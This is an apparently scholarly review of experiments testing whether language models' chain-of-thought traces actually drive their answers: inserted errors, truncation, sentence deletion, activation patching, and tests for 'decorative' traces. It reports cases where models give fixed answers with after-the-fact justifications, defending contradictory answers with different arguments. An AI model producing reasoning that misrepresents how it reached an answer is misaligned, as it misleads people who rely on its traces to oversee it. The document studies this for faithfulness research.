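Trouche and colleagues conclude that the arguments were mostly justifications for answers people already had. The order of events supports this, since an argument written after an answer can't have produced it. But such an argument may still accurately describe how the person reached the answer, as may a trace written after the answer is fixed. Some people also changed their minds while writing, so the figures don't show that writing never affects the answer.

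When the same people later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, those who hadn't noticed the switch rejected 58% of them, including 69% of the arguments for wrong answers. Many people had therefore let flaws stand that they were able to act on, perhaps because they had written the arguments themselves and agreed with the conclusions.

### Who counts as having noticed

Trouche and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the people who noticed the switch, because someone who recognizes her own argument is no longer judging a stranger's. But the exclusion left a group with a smaller share of people who had solved the problem. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%.

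*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, raises the skeptical possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they missed the switch and why many kept an answer they had never given. It doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, since telling them apart requires some attention to the content.

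The exclusion was probably also too broad. Of the people who said they had noticed the switch, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could identify the switched problem. Some of the others may have said they noticed only because the researchers had just described the trick. The results for people who failed to notice are still informative, but the 56% does not estimate how often people in general would reject their own arguments.

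People who notice an alteration may differ from those who miss it even before it happens. In Pereira and colleagues' second experiment, those who caught the added word had accepted only 80% of genuine words on the first three lists, compared with 93% for those who missed it. The third experiment gave similar figures, 78% and 92%. The people who noticed seem to have had a stricter standard for accepting any word, which led them to reject the false word but also some real ones. Excluding them from the analysis would leave a group that trusted the file more and make dependence on it look stronger.

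In one analysis, Johansson and colleagues discarded all trials after a person's first detection, because someone who has caught one swap will start looking for others. This gives a better estimate of how often an unsuspecting person notices a swap, but it provides little evidence about what people do once they know that a record can be false.

People can also correct a record without suspecting that anyone has altered it. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), researchers moved three of each person's marks on a questionnaire by more than half the length of the scale. When people later discussed their answers, they corrected 61% of these changes and accepted the other 39%. Many of those who made corrections assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The researchers classified them as not having detected the manipulation, and removed only eight people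 who had. Like Logan and Crump's typists, people took the blame for an error that someone else had made, but here they also corrected it. A count of people who suspected tampering would miss most of these corrections.

The opposite problem is that people may notice a change and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, where 41 people chose between two photographs on a computer in each of 30 trials. In eight of the trials, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected for five seconds, then asked them to explain their choice. People mentioned the swap in 56% of these trials. After the experiment, the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. People identified 84% of the swapped pairs and rarely picked one that had not been swapped.

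Thirty of the 41 had described the changes before the researchers explained anything, which makes it less likely that they worked out the swaps only afterward, by remembering which photographs they had preferred. Their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, including on swaps that people did not mention. Wider pupils don't prove that a person was aware of a swap, but together with what people said, they make it likely that many had noticed at the time.

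Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the photographs they were shown. Their explanations would have looked like choice blindness to anyone who read only the transcript.

These results don't show that everyone in the 2005 study secretly noticed. Grassi and colleagues gave people more swaps and more time to look, and a computer glitch is easier to suspect than a card trick. On the first swap, only 24% of their participants spoke up, fairly close to the earlier figures, while 76% later picked that swap out. Participants neither mentioned nor later identified 7% of all swaps, so some probably went unnoticed. Their pupils widened only slightly on these swaps, but the researchers had usable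 pupil recordings for only 16 such trials, too few to tell whether people had reacted.

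## The case that carried-forward errors show the trace is used

If someone secretly alters a person's written work, that person can often rely on their memory of the original. A language model has only the text, so if its answer changes to match an edit, the obvious explanation is that it used the edited text. This is the most direct argument that models use their reasoning traces.

### The argument from a targeted change

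In the problem about pens, if a model has written that the shopkeeper starts with v pens, the answer should be

2 × (v − 5)

An edit to 26 should therefore give 42, an edit to 27 should give 44, and an edit to 23 should give 36. If the model's answers change to match, it must be calculating from the written number, because nothing in the question leads to 42 or 44. A model that had already worked out the answer would still answer 38. If the edit merely confused the model, it might give a wrong answer, but there would be no particular reason for that answer to be 42.

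The argument therefore depends on the model giving the predicted wrong answer. A fall in accuracy shows that the edit had some effect, but not that the model calculated with the edited number.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran a nearly ideal version of this test. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply by writing out each digit and carry. Then, on products of two 4-digit numbers, they replaced one number in the model's trace with a random one and compared the final answer with a simulation of what the new number should produce.

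In one case the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so it should write 1 and carry 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4, which should raise the tens digit by 2, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. The final answer matched the simulation in 7,383 of 9,999 runs (74%). The final answers have seven or eight digits, so very few of the matches can be accidental.

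About half of the failures came from shortcuts. When the model multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, for example, it wrote out every digit and carry, but changing a carry did not change the result. It had apparently learned to copy 7,967 and put zeros at the end. A single trace can therefore contain some numbers the model uses and others it doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues had trained the model on exactly this layout. Their result shows that a model can learn to use written numbers like variables in a program, but a general-purpose assistant may not use its own looser prose that way.

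### Errors that models made themselves

Researchers first studied carried-forward errors in traces they had not altered. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, had GPT-3 and GPT-4 solve multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph that links every intermediate value to the values it depends on. This let them separate three kinds of error, shown here with the pens:

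| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The inputs are right but the calculation is wrong | 4 × 6 = 26 |
| Propagation | The calculation is right but an input is wrong | 26 − 5 = 21 |
| Restoration | The value is right but the calculation is wrong | 26 − 5 = 19 |

Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, as one would expect if models calculate from what they have written. But when models multiplied 4-digit by 2-digit numbers, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of their correct final answers followed at least one error in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized many of these products.

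They also argued that errors compound as problems get longer. Let ε be the chance of a new error at each step, and let c be the highest chance that a wrong value leads back to the right one by luck. If sₙ is the probability of having the right value after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers solutions that were right and stayed right, and the second covers solutions that were wrong and returned to the right value by luck. As n grows, the upper limit on sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a 0.1% chance of a lucky return, a very long calculation would end with the right value at most about 9% of the time.

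This calculation leaves out deliberate correction, which many newer reasoning models attempt. It also assumes that each step depends on the one before. If the model took its answer directly from the question, errors in the trace would not accumulate in the answer. Falling accuracy on longer problems is therefore consistent with models using their traces, but longer problems are also harder in other ways.

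Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could show only a correlation between what a model wrote and the text before it. An error in a trace and an error in the answer can have a common cause. If a model misreads "4 boxes" as "5 boxes", it might write 30 pens in the trace and separately work out an answer based on 30 pens. The answer would agree with the trace even if the model never used the trace.

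The same problem affects a more recent observation by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They examined a 1-billion-parameter model's mistakes on grade-school word problems and found that early errors typically ran through to the end of the trace. This shows that errors carry forward even when no experimenter has inserted them. But because the researchers were studying how models fail, all 601 traces they sorted had wrong answers. Traces in which the model made an early error and recovered would not have been among them, so the sample can't show how often errors carry forward.

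Inserting an error avoids both problems. The experimenter chooses the error, so it can't come from the model's misreading of the question, and the experimenter can count every outcome. But the model might never have written such an error itself, so some researchers resample steps instead.

### Wrong answers that don't follow the error

Many experiments with inserted errors report only how far accuracy fell. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to grade-school word problems and asked them to finish. They compared correct openings with openings corrupted in five ways, using 100 problems for each.

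| Change to the opening steps | Average fall in accuracy | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in one equation | 18.0 points | 58 points (Ministral 3B) |
| Different units, such as seconds for minutes | 8.6 points | 33 points (Ministral 3B) |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 points | 17 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 15 points (Ministral 3B) |
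| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 points | 6 points (Ministral 3B) |

Arithmetic errors hurt the two smallest models most. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%. Most of the large models lost less than 10 points, and some of them openly corrected the error.

Irrelevant additions had almost no effect, which suggests that odd text alone did not disrupt the small models. The comparison is imperfect because some padded solutions still contained the right answer.

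The accuracy figures also combine very different kinds of wrong answer. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. The researchers changed the total from 56 to 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved it and answered 27. This is the predicted wrong answer and good evidence that the model used the 54.

In another problem, someone does 30 squats one day and adds 5 each day after that. The opening steps correctly reached 40 + 5 = 45, but then included the claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as growing by 5 each day, and answered 60. The false equation evidently changed how the model interpreted the problem, but the model did not calculate 60 from the 4. The accuracy figures count both 27 and 60 as wrong answers.

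The results for units are even harder to interpret because many of the questions did not say which unit the answer should be in, so a model that continued correctly in seconds might receive no credit. Some of the answers that contributed to the 8.6-point fall may have followed the trace without any error in reasoning.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted longer passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some passages were empty rambling. Others worked through an unrelated question, a slightly different question, or the right question incorrectly. Accuracy fell after every kind of passage, by as much as 92% of its original level.

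Recognizing a bad passage evidently does not ensure that a model will abandon it. The larger models could almost always identify an unrelated passage as unrelated when asked, but they were worse than the smaller models at recovering from a short one, the first tenth of a solution to another problem. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other families of models showed similar patterns.

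Yang and colleagues also read 30 of the largest model's failures after these short passages. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated problem. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check its work on the wrong problem. These transcripts are better evidence than the accuracy figures because they show that the inserted text determined what the model did next. But they don't show the model calculating from a particular value.

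### Earlier output as a pattern to continue

A model's earlier output can also affect later answers that don't need any value from it. Hu and Lewis (2024) tested this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* with the n-back task, which psychologists use to study working memory. The model sees letters one at a time and has to say whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In the 2-back version, Gemma 2 27B started well, but about halfway through the 24 letters it became more likely to compare each letter with the one just before it.

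Hu and Lewis tested whether the model's own errors were causing this drift by planting responses in its history that followed the 1-back rule. The more of these the history contained, the more often the model applied the 1-back rule. Planted responses that followed the correct rule had less influence on later responses.

The planted responses clearly affected what the model did next. It seems to have picked up a way of doing the task from them. It wasn't relying on its earlier responses to store the letters it needed, because those were all in the user's messages.

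Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a less specific effect. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an error that simply carried forward would not have lowered the score.

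The researchers then filled the history with artificial answers, some of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Since the scoring already allowed for wrong totals, the models must have made new errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

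If so, each error makes the next one more likely, and accuracy should fall even faster with length than in the calculation by Dziri and colleagues, which assumes a constant error rate. An important exception was Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, which were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have ignored the earlier errors rather than corrected them.

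An inserted error can lead to a wrong answer by changing the rule the model follows or by making the model more error-prone. Either effect could explain an answer of 41 dollars after an edit to 26 pens, but neither plausibly explains an answer of 42 that becomes 44 when the edit is to 27 pens instead.

### Copying a stated result

A model can also produce the predicted wrong answer without calculating anything. If the last line of an edited trace contains "42 dollars", the model can copy it, much as some students copied the word that researchers had added to their saved lists.

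Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, found a striking example. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and got 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the result, so that it read 159,973,389,714,262, and gave the trace back to the model as its previous thinking. In its new solution, the model reached the last addition with the right numbers:

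159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082

The model then wrote the altered total, even though it didn't follow from the correct numbers on the page.

Cui and colleagues also altered one digit in the traces for six word problems. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result every time, while o3-mini never did. Six problems are too few to estimate how often this happens. The models also received the trace in a new message, which may have made them more likely to treat it as information from the user.

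Copying could also explain part of the evidence in other studies. The full-length wrong solutions that Yang and colleagues inserted usually ended with a stated answer. Some of the edits by Zhu and colleagues changed the final product, and the model could match the simulation by repeating the altered product. The 74% success rate therefore probably overstates how often the model calculated from an altered number.

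If a model copies its answer from the trace, the answer depends on the trace, so copying counts as causal use. But copying shows only that the model used the line it copied, and the steps leading to that line may have had no effect.

The best reply is to change an early step and delete everything after it, so that the predicted answer doesn't appear in the text. GPT-4o-mini couldn't have copied 27 buttons from an opening that stopped at 54, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B couldn't have copied 59,471 from a trace that stopped at the altered carry. Once a model has written the number, it may well copy it into the answer, but it first has to calculate the number from the edited value.

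*Breaking the Chain* provides similar evidence from a task with more complicated steps. Models graded students' chemistry answers by marking six to eight statements true or false and then adding up the points for each. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. The grade was not in the edited list, so the models had to calculate it. Qwen3-32B gave the grade implied by the edited marks 86% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3-235B did so 83% of the time.

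Without first writing a list of marks, the 12 models in the study gave the correct grade only 27% of the time on average. The high scores after editing must therefore have come mostly from the marks, although some small models followed the edits much less often.

### Whether the model needed the trace

A model that calculates from an altered number may not have needed the original one. Similarly, a driver who knows the way home might follow a navigation app down the wrong road. The wrong turn shows that she was following the app, but she could have got home without it.

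Similarly, a model that answers 42 has given the written 26 priority over the question, but without the trace it might still have reached 38 from the question.

Gemma 3 4B may have followed wrong steps that it didn't need. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, its accuracy fell 56 points when a step contained an arithmetic error, but it scored 91% whether or not steps were missing. However, the model could write the missing steps in its own reply, so it may still have needed to write them somewhere.

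If models follow the text mainly when they have no easy alternative, errors should carry forward more often on harder problems. Jia and Mu found this pattern in Gemma 2 9B. The model went on to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time when they altered numbers or operators in its solutions to grade-school word problems, but 64.5% of the time when they altered numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic. They included only problems that the model had solved correctly before the edit, so it was capable of reaching the right answer in both cases.

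The difference suggests the model depended more on its written steps when the arithmetic was harder. But it could also arise if the model used its steps equally in both tasks and was better at repairing errors in the easier one. A model can easily correct a wrong product for 4 × 6, even if it would normally have read the 24 from the trace. The figures also include all wrong answers, not only the one that would follow from the edit.

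A more direct check is whether the model can solve the problem without a trace. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of their model to give only the answer. It began to struggle with products of two 3-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, while the version that showed its steps was almost always right. The model therefore had no reliable way to multiply two 4-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

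Much larger models have similar limits. In 2025 tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn if they had to answer immediately. Models could add many more when they wrote out the steps first.

These results show that models need to write something before they can answer, but a trace might help only by giving the network more time to compute, regardless of its content. To show that a model needs the content, both tests must be run on the same task. The model should fail without a trace, and changing a number in the trace should change the answer as arithmetic predicts. Zhu and colleagues' model usually passed both tests in long multiplication.

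## The case that unchanged answers show the trace is idle

Many models fail one or both of these tests. They can solve the problem without writing anything first, or they keep the right answer after someone corrupts a step that leads to it. If a model still answers 38 after the edit to 26, it must have got that answer from somewhere else, most likely the question.

This much is hard to dispute, provided the answer depends on the corrupted step. The usual further conclusion, that the correct trace was probably idle too, doesn't follow so easily. It assumes that if the model could get 38 from the question when the trace was wrong, it could have done the same when the trace was right. But a student who looks back at the screen when she forgets a number may still rely on her memory the rest of the time. The model may also have rebuilt the 24 from another part of the trace, or read the error and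 corrected it without comment.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

The original evidence comes from 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who collected 100 traces for each question and split them into sentences, about four per trace. They then ran two tests for reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is settled.

The first test, early answering, cuts the trace short. Lanham and colleagues illustrate it with 5!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 5. In the full trace, the model writes out the product, calculates 120 and states the answer. The researchers ask for the answer with no trace, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. If the model already answers 120 after one sentence, the later sentences made no difference. In the second test, the inserted-error test, they change the 120 to 100.

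The researchers scored each set of questions from 0, if the answer never changed, to 1, if it always did, averaging over the places where they had cut or corrupted the trace.

| Questions | Right without a trace | Right with a trace | Change after a cut | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
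| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder grade-school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier grade-school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems.

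Adding a mistake to the reasoning changed more answers than cutting the reasoning short on every set of questions. Cutting it short shows whether the model needs the rest of the text, while a mistake can also mislead a model that doesn't need it. Some of the extra changes may be due to chance, because the model wrote a new ending after each mistake.

How much the traces improved accuracy was a poor predictor of how much they influenced the answers. On the logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one point, but the scores for change were the second highest. The traces must have turned some wrong answers into right ones and nearly as many right answers into wrong ones.

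Some unchanged answers in the second test have explanations other than an idle trace. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been real mistakes. The multiple-choice format can also hide a mistake's effect. The model often chose the closest option when its result was not listed, so a slightly wrong number could still lead to the right letter.

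Two further tests suggest that where traces improved accuracy, their content mattered. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on exact phrasing.

### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model ignores its trace when it can already answer the question, so they compared models of different sizes. To save computing time, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with a trace as without one. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer less often than one with 13 billion. Larger models also changed their answers less often on addition problems, and models of any size changed them less often on easier sums.

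High accuracy alone could produce much of this pattern. On the easier science questions, the largest model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so the two sets of answers had to agree on at least 92% of the questions. That would be true even if the model took its answer entirely from the trace whenever it wrote one. On the algebra problems, where accuracy was 28% and 43%, the two sets of answers could have differed far more often.

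*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with other families of models and found that a normalized version of the measure closely tracked accuracy. In Llama 2 models, the decline with size seemed to start below 7 billion parameters, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that it started at 13 billion. *Lie to Me* (2026) found no strong relation between size and faithfulness in 12 newer reasoning models, though it measured faithfulness differently, using a language model's judgments.

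The size result therefore mainly shows that more capable models can answer more questions without a trace. It is little evidence that their traces are idle on questions that are hard for them.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) later reported similar tests on 16 much newer models. The basic test was to delete one sentence from a trace and see whether the answer changed. With Claude Opus 4.6, a deletion changed the answer to a medical question less than 2% of the time. On grade-school word problems, the figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, but over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models.

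A trace can matter even when deleting one sentence rarely changes the answer. Deleting a sentence changed only 1.4% of Kimi-K2.5's answers to the word problems. Yet the model solved 96% of them with a trace and 2% when it had to answer directly, so the trace clearly helped. Deleting any one sentence can often leave the answer unchanged because other sentences contain the same information. If someone deletes "24 − 5 = 19" from the pens trace, the next line still contains the 19.

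An answer stated at the end of the trace can have an even stronger effect. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, removed only the final answer line from solutions to grade-school word problems. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, then became about 19 times less sensitive to corruption in the last part of the trace. Most of that part's apparent importance had come from the answer line. If a researcher corrupts an early step but leaves such a line in place, the model may give the same answer because it copied that line.

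Better evidence of idle traces comes from tasks where writing a trace brings little benefit and deleting a sentence from it has little effect. Basu and Chakraborty found nine such pairings of a model and a task. When Claude Opus wrote a trace, for example, it was 5 points less accurate at judging whether a film review was positive, and deleting a sentence changed 15% of its answers. In a test with artificial reviews, however, deletions changed 35% of Claude's answers when the review gave conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, compared with 3% when it gave a single cue.

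Their highest figures are harder to accept. Deleting a sentence changed 88% of o4-mini's answers about film reviews. There are only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would keep its answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw just one sentence of its trace, it recovered its answer only 1.6% of the time, again far below chance. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, which would make it look more dependent on each sentence than it was.

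Counting changed answers can also miss smaller effects, because a model can become less confident without changing its answer. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted single steps and measured the loss of confidence on a scale where 0 means no effect. The score for Llama 3.1 8B was 97 on grade-school word problems, 21 on logical deduction questions and 0.6 on bracket-matching problems, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. How much a model depends on its steps can therefore vary greatly from task to task.

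Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, looked for this independence inside the network. They penalized unfaithful reasoning to try to make a model rely on its trace. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the model's activations with those from another run, to measure how much the trace affected the answer. The answers often did not depend on the trace's content, even when the trace was long and detailed. This is closer to direct evidence than an unchanged answer, because the researchers altered the path from trace to answer that they wanted to measure.

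### When a model can follow the error but doesn't

An unchanged answer could also mean that the model failed to understand the altered step. To help rule this out, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (Saffarini, 2026) defines a trace as decorative if the answer stays the same after the researcher inserts an error, even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. In the pens example, the model would normally answer 38, but 42 when told to follow the written steps.

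Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems and corrupted each trace in four ways: wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. By this definition, the trace did not drive the answer in roughly a fifth of the 1,320 trials.

The extra condition is useful because a model that can work out 42 from the altered trace must be able to read the 26 and calculate with it. But the condition shows only what the model can do when asked. A model that ignored the trace would meet the definition, and so would one that read the trace and corrected the 26 to 24. In a companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini describes a faithful trace as one whose steps causally drive the answer. Correct steps may drive a model's answer even when wrong ones do not.

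The result is harder to interpret because the model had to give two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. A model that gives 38 as its from-scratch answer has done what the researcher asked. That shows it can solve the problem without the corrupted steps, but not how it reached 38 the first time.

Deleting a step also differs from the other three corruptions because it puts nothing false into the trace. The model can fill the gap and reach the correct answer, 38, while using the rest of the trace. Aravindan and Kejriwal likewise found that missing steps did much less damage than wrong arithmetic.

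Saffarini classed 56.1% of the trials as faithful and a fifth as decorative, which leaves about a quarter in neither group. In some of those, the model may have given an unrelated answer or failed to repeat the corrupted reasoning. The newest models had the highest rates of faithfulness (67% to 69%) and the smallest had the lowest (35% to 42%), the reverse of the pattern Lanham and colleagues found. Newer models may depend more on their traces, or they may just be better at following a faulty argument when asked.

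Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. The models found the error in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. Models that so rarely spot an error when asked seem less likely to have silently corrected it, but the detection rate depends heavily on the trace's format. When the traces used a fixed "Step 1, Step 2" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to the models matching pieces of text.

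### Right answers with invalid traces

Researchers can also look for traces with errors that nobody inserted. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a study from September 2026, used artificial word problems because a program can check each step, whereas in ordinary prose a person has to judge whether each step is valid. Each problem relates quantities, such as the number of organs in each manatee, and asks for one of them. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers start again from 0 after 22, and 21 + 18 is 16. The program checks whether each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

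The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, the hardest they tried, 31.6% of the right answers did (750 of 2,376).

In many of these traces, the error made no difference to the result, so this finding does not establish that nearly a third of the right answers on hard problems came from outside the trace. Just over half of the invalid traces contained no errors of form or arithmetic, and 377 of those had a step that used the wrong quantity.

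In 234 of the 377 cases, the step still produced the right value. In one trace, the model should have added 7 to the number of organs in an owl but added it to the number of cells, which made no difference because both numbers were 0. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by 0. In the remaining 24, the error canceled out or the model never used the value again. The model could therefore have reached the right answer in all 377 cases by calculating from what it had written. Most of the other invalid traces broke the required format, for example by using a symbol that the model had never defined.

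The models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems give much stronger evidence. In one problem, a bass had 11 of a certain bone, a shark had the same number of another bone, and the model had to say how many bones the shark had. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and canned broth in which every value was 0, then correctly answered 11, which it cannot have calculated from that trace.

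Short problems account for most of these models' 82% success rate. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with 11.

| Training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No traces | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were almost useless on the longest problems. On familiar problems, models did slightly better with no trace than with a swapped one. A network of this size could evidently solve short problems internally but needed a relevant trace for long ones.

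However, a trace could be useful without being valid. In another version, the researchers shuffled the contents of the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, about three times the rate of the model without traces. An answer that stays the same when the trace is scrambled may still depend on what remains in the trace.

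The researchers warn that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid. They say they did not measure whether the traces record the computation behind the answers, and they caution against extrapolating directly from these small models to frontier systems.

### Errors in ordinary traces

If the traces of ordinary models were often idle, we would expect to find correct answers after uncorrected errors, because an error in an idle trace does not affect the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched for such cases, which Dziri and colleagues had called restoration errors. They took one solution per problem from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had a language model check every step for mistakes that the solution later corrected without comment.

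Silent corrections were very rare. On grade-school word problems, they appeared in at most 0.12% of each model's right answers. On harder mathematics and physics problems, the share was between 0.2% and 2.1%.

Some of these cases were barely errors. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o used y for the number left and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, without mentioning the earlier equation. But it had written the relation correctly in words just before the faulty equation, so it could have taken the right meaning from its own text.

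Arcuschin and colleagues concluded that the only restoration errors they found were likely due to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the problem during training and remembered the answer. They describe their evidence of memorization as minimal. It includes two models recalling details of old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition not included in this search. But if contamination explains these errors, the few traces containing them were probably idle, since a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out.

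The low rates are evidence against frequent bypass only if the traces contained enough errors. If a model makes an error in one trace in a hundred, silent corrections could appear in only about 1% of its answers, even if no trace affected the answer. A more informative figure would be the share of traces with an early error that still led to the right answer. Neither study provides it, because Arcuschin and colleagues report silent corrections as a share of all right answers, while the traces that Misra and colleagues sorted all had wrong answers.

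Arcuschin and colleagues found clearer signs of fixed answers by asking 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 99% of its responses, and in the example they give, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it still answered no 63% of the time. In that example, it defended the same answer with a different argument, that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

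By their criteria, 13% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs showed this kind of inconsistency, but only 0.04% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did when it reasoned at length before answering. They acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts could then produce the answer. But they also found that a model's activations partly encoded its bias toward yes or no before it began to reason. This suggests that the answer was settled in advance, although an early leaning toward no could still affect the answer through the trace, by changing which facts the model writes down.

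## The case that recovery shows the trace is read and checked

A model can also keep its answer because it read the error and corrected it. If it writes "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24" after the inserted 26, the edit changed its reasoning, since without the edit there would have been no error to correct. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this effect.

The argument is strongest when the model calculates with the error and corrects it only after getting a result that looks wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.3 70B. A building has 15 floors with 8 units each, tenants occupy three-quarters of the units, and the model has to say how many are empty. The altered opening put 6 units on each floor, for a total of 90. The model took three-quarters of 90, got 67.5, and wrote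 that a building can't have half a unit. It then went back to the problem, found the 8 and correctly answered 30. People catch many of their own errors this way too. The answer is the same as it would have been without the edit, but the model plainly used the 90 in its working.

### How often models recover

Silver and colleagues had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model introduced an error, and the first model then continued from the altered text. These are the results on grade-school word problems:

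| Model | Right without an error | Right after an error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% |
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% | 9% |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which are trained to work at length before they answer. The other five models had no such training, but the two largest gave the right answer more than 40% of the time. Silver and colleagues infer that training for reasoning strengthens an ability models already have.

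The table combines open and silent recoveries. In one silent recovery, an edit had changed a carton of ice cream from 15 servings to 20, and Nemo 12B divided by 15 without mentioning the 20. The table also doesn't show which errors are easiest for models to catch.

### Which errors models catch

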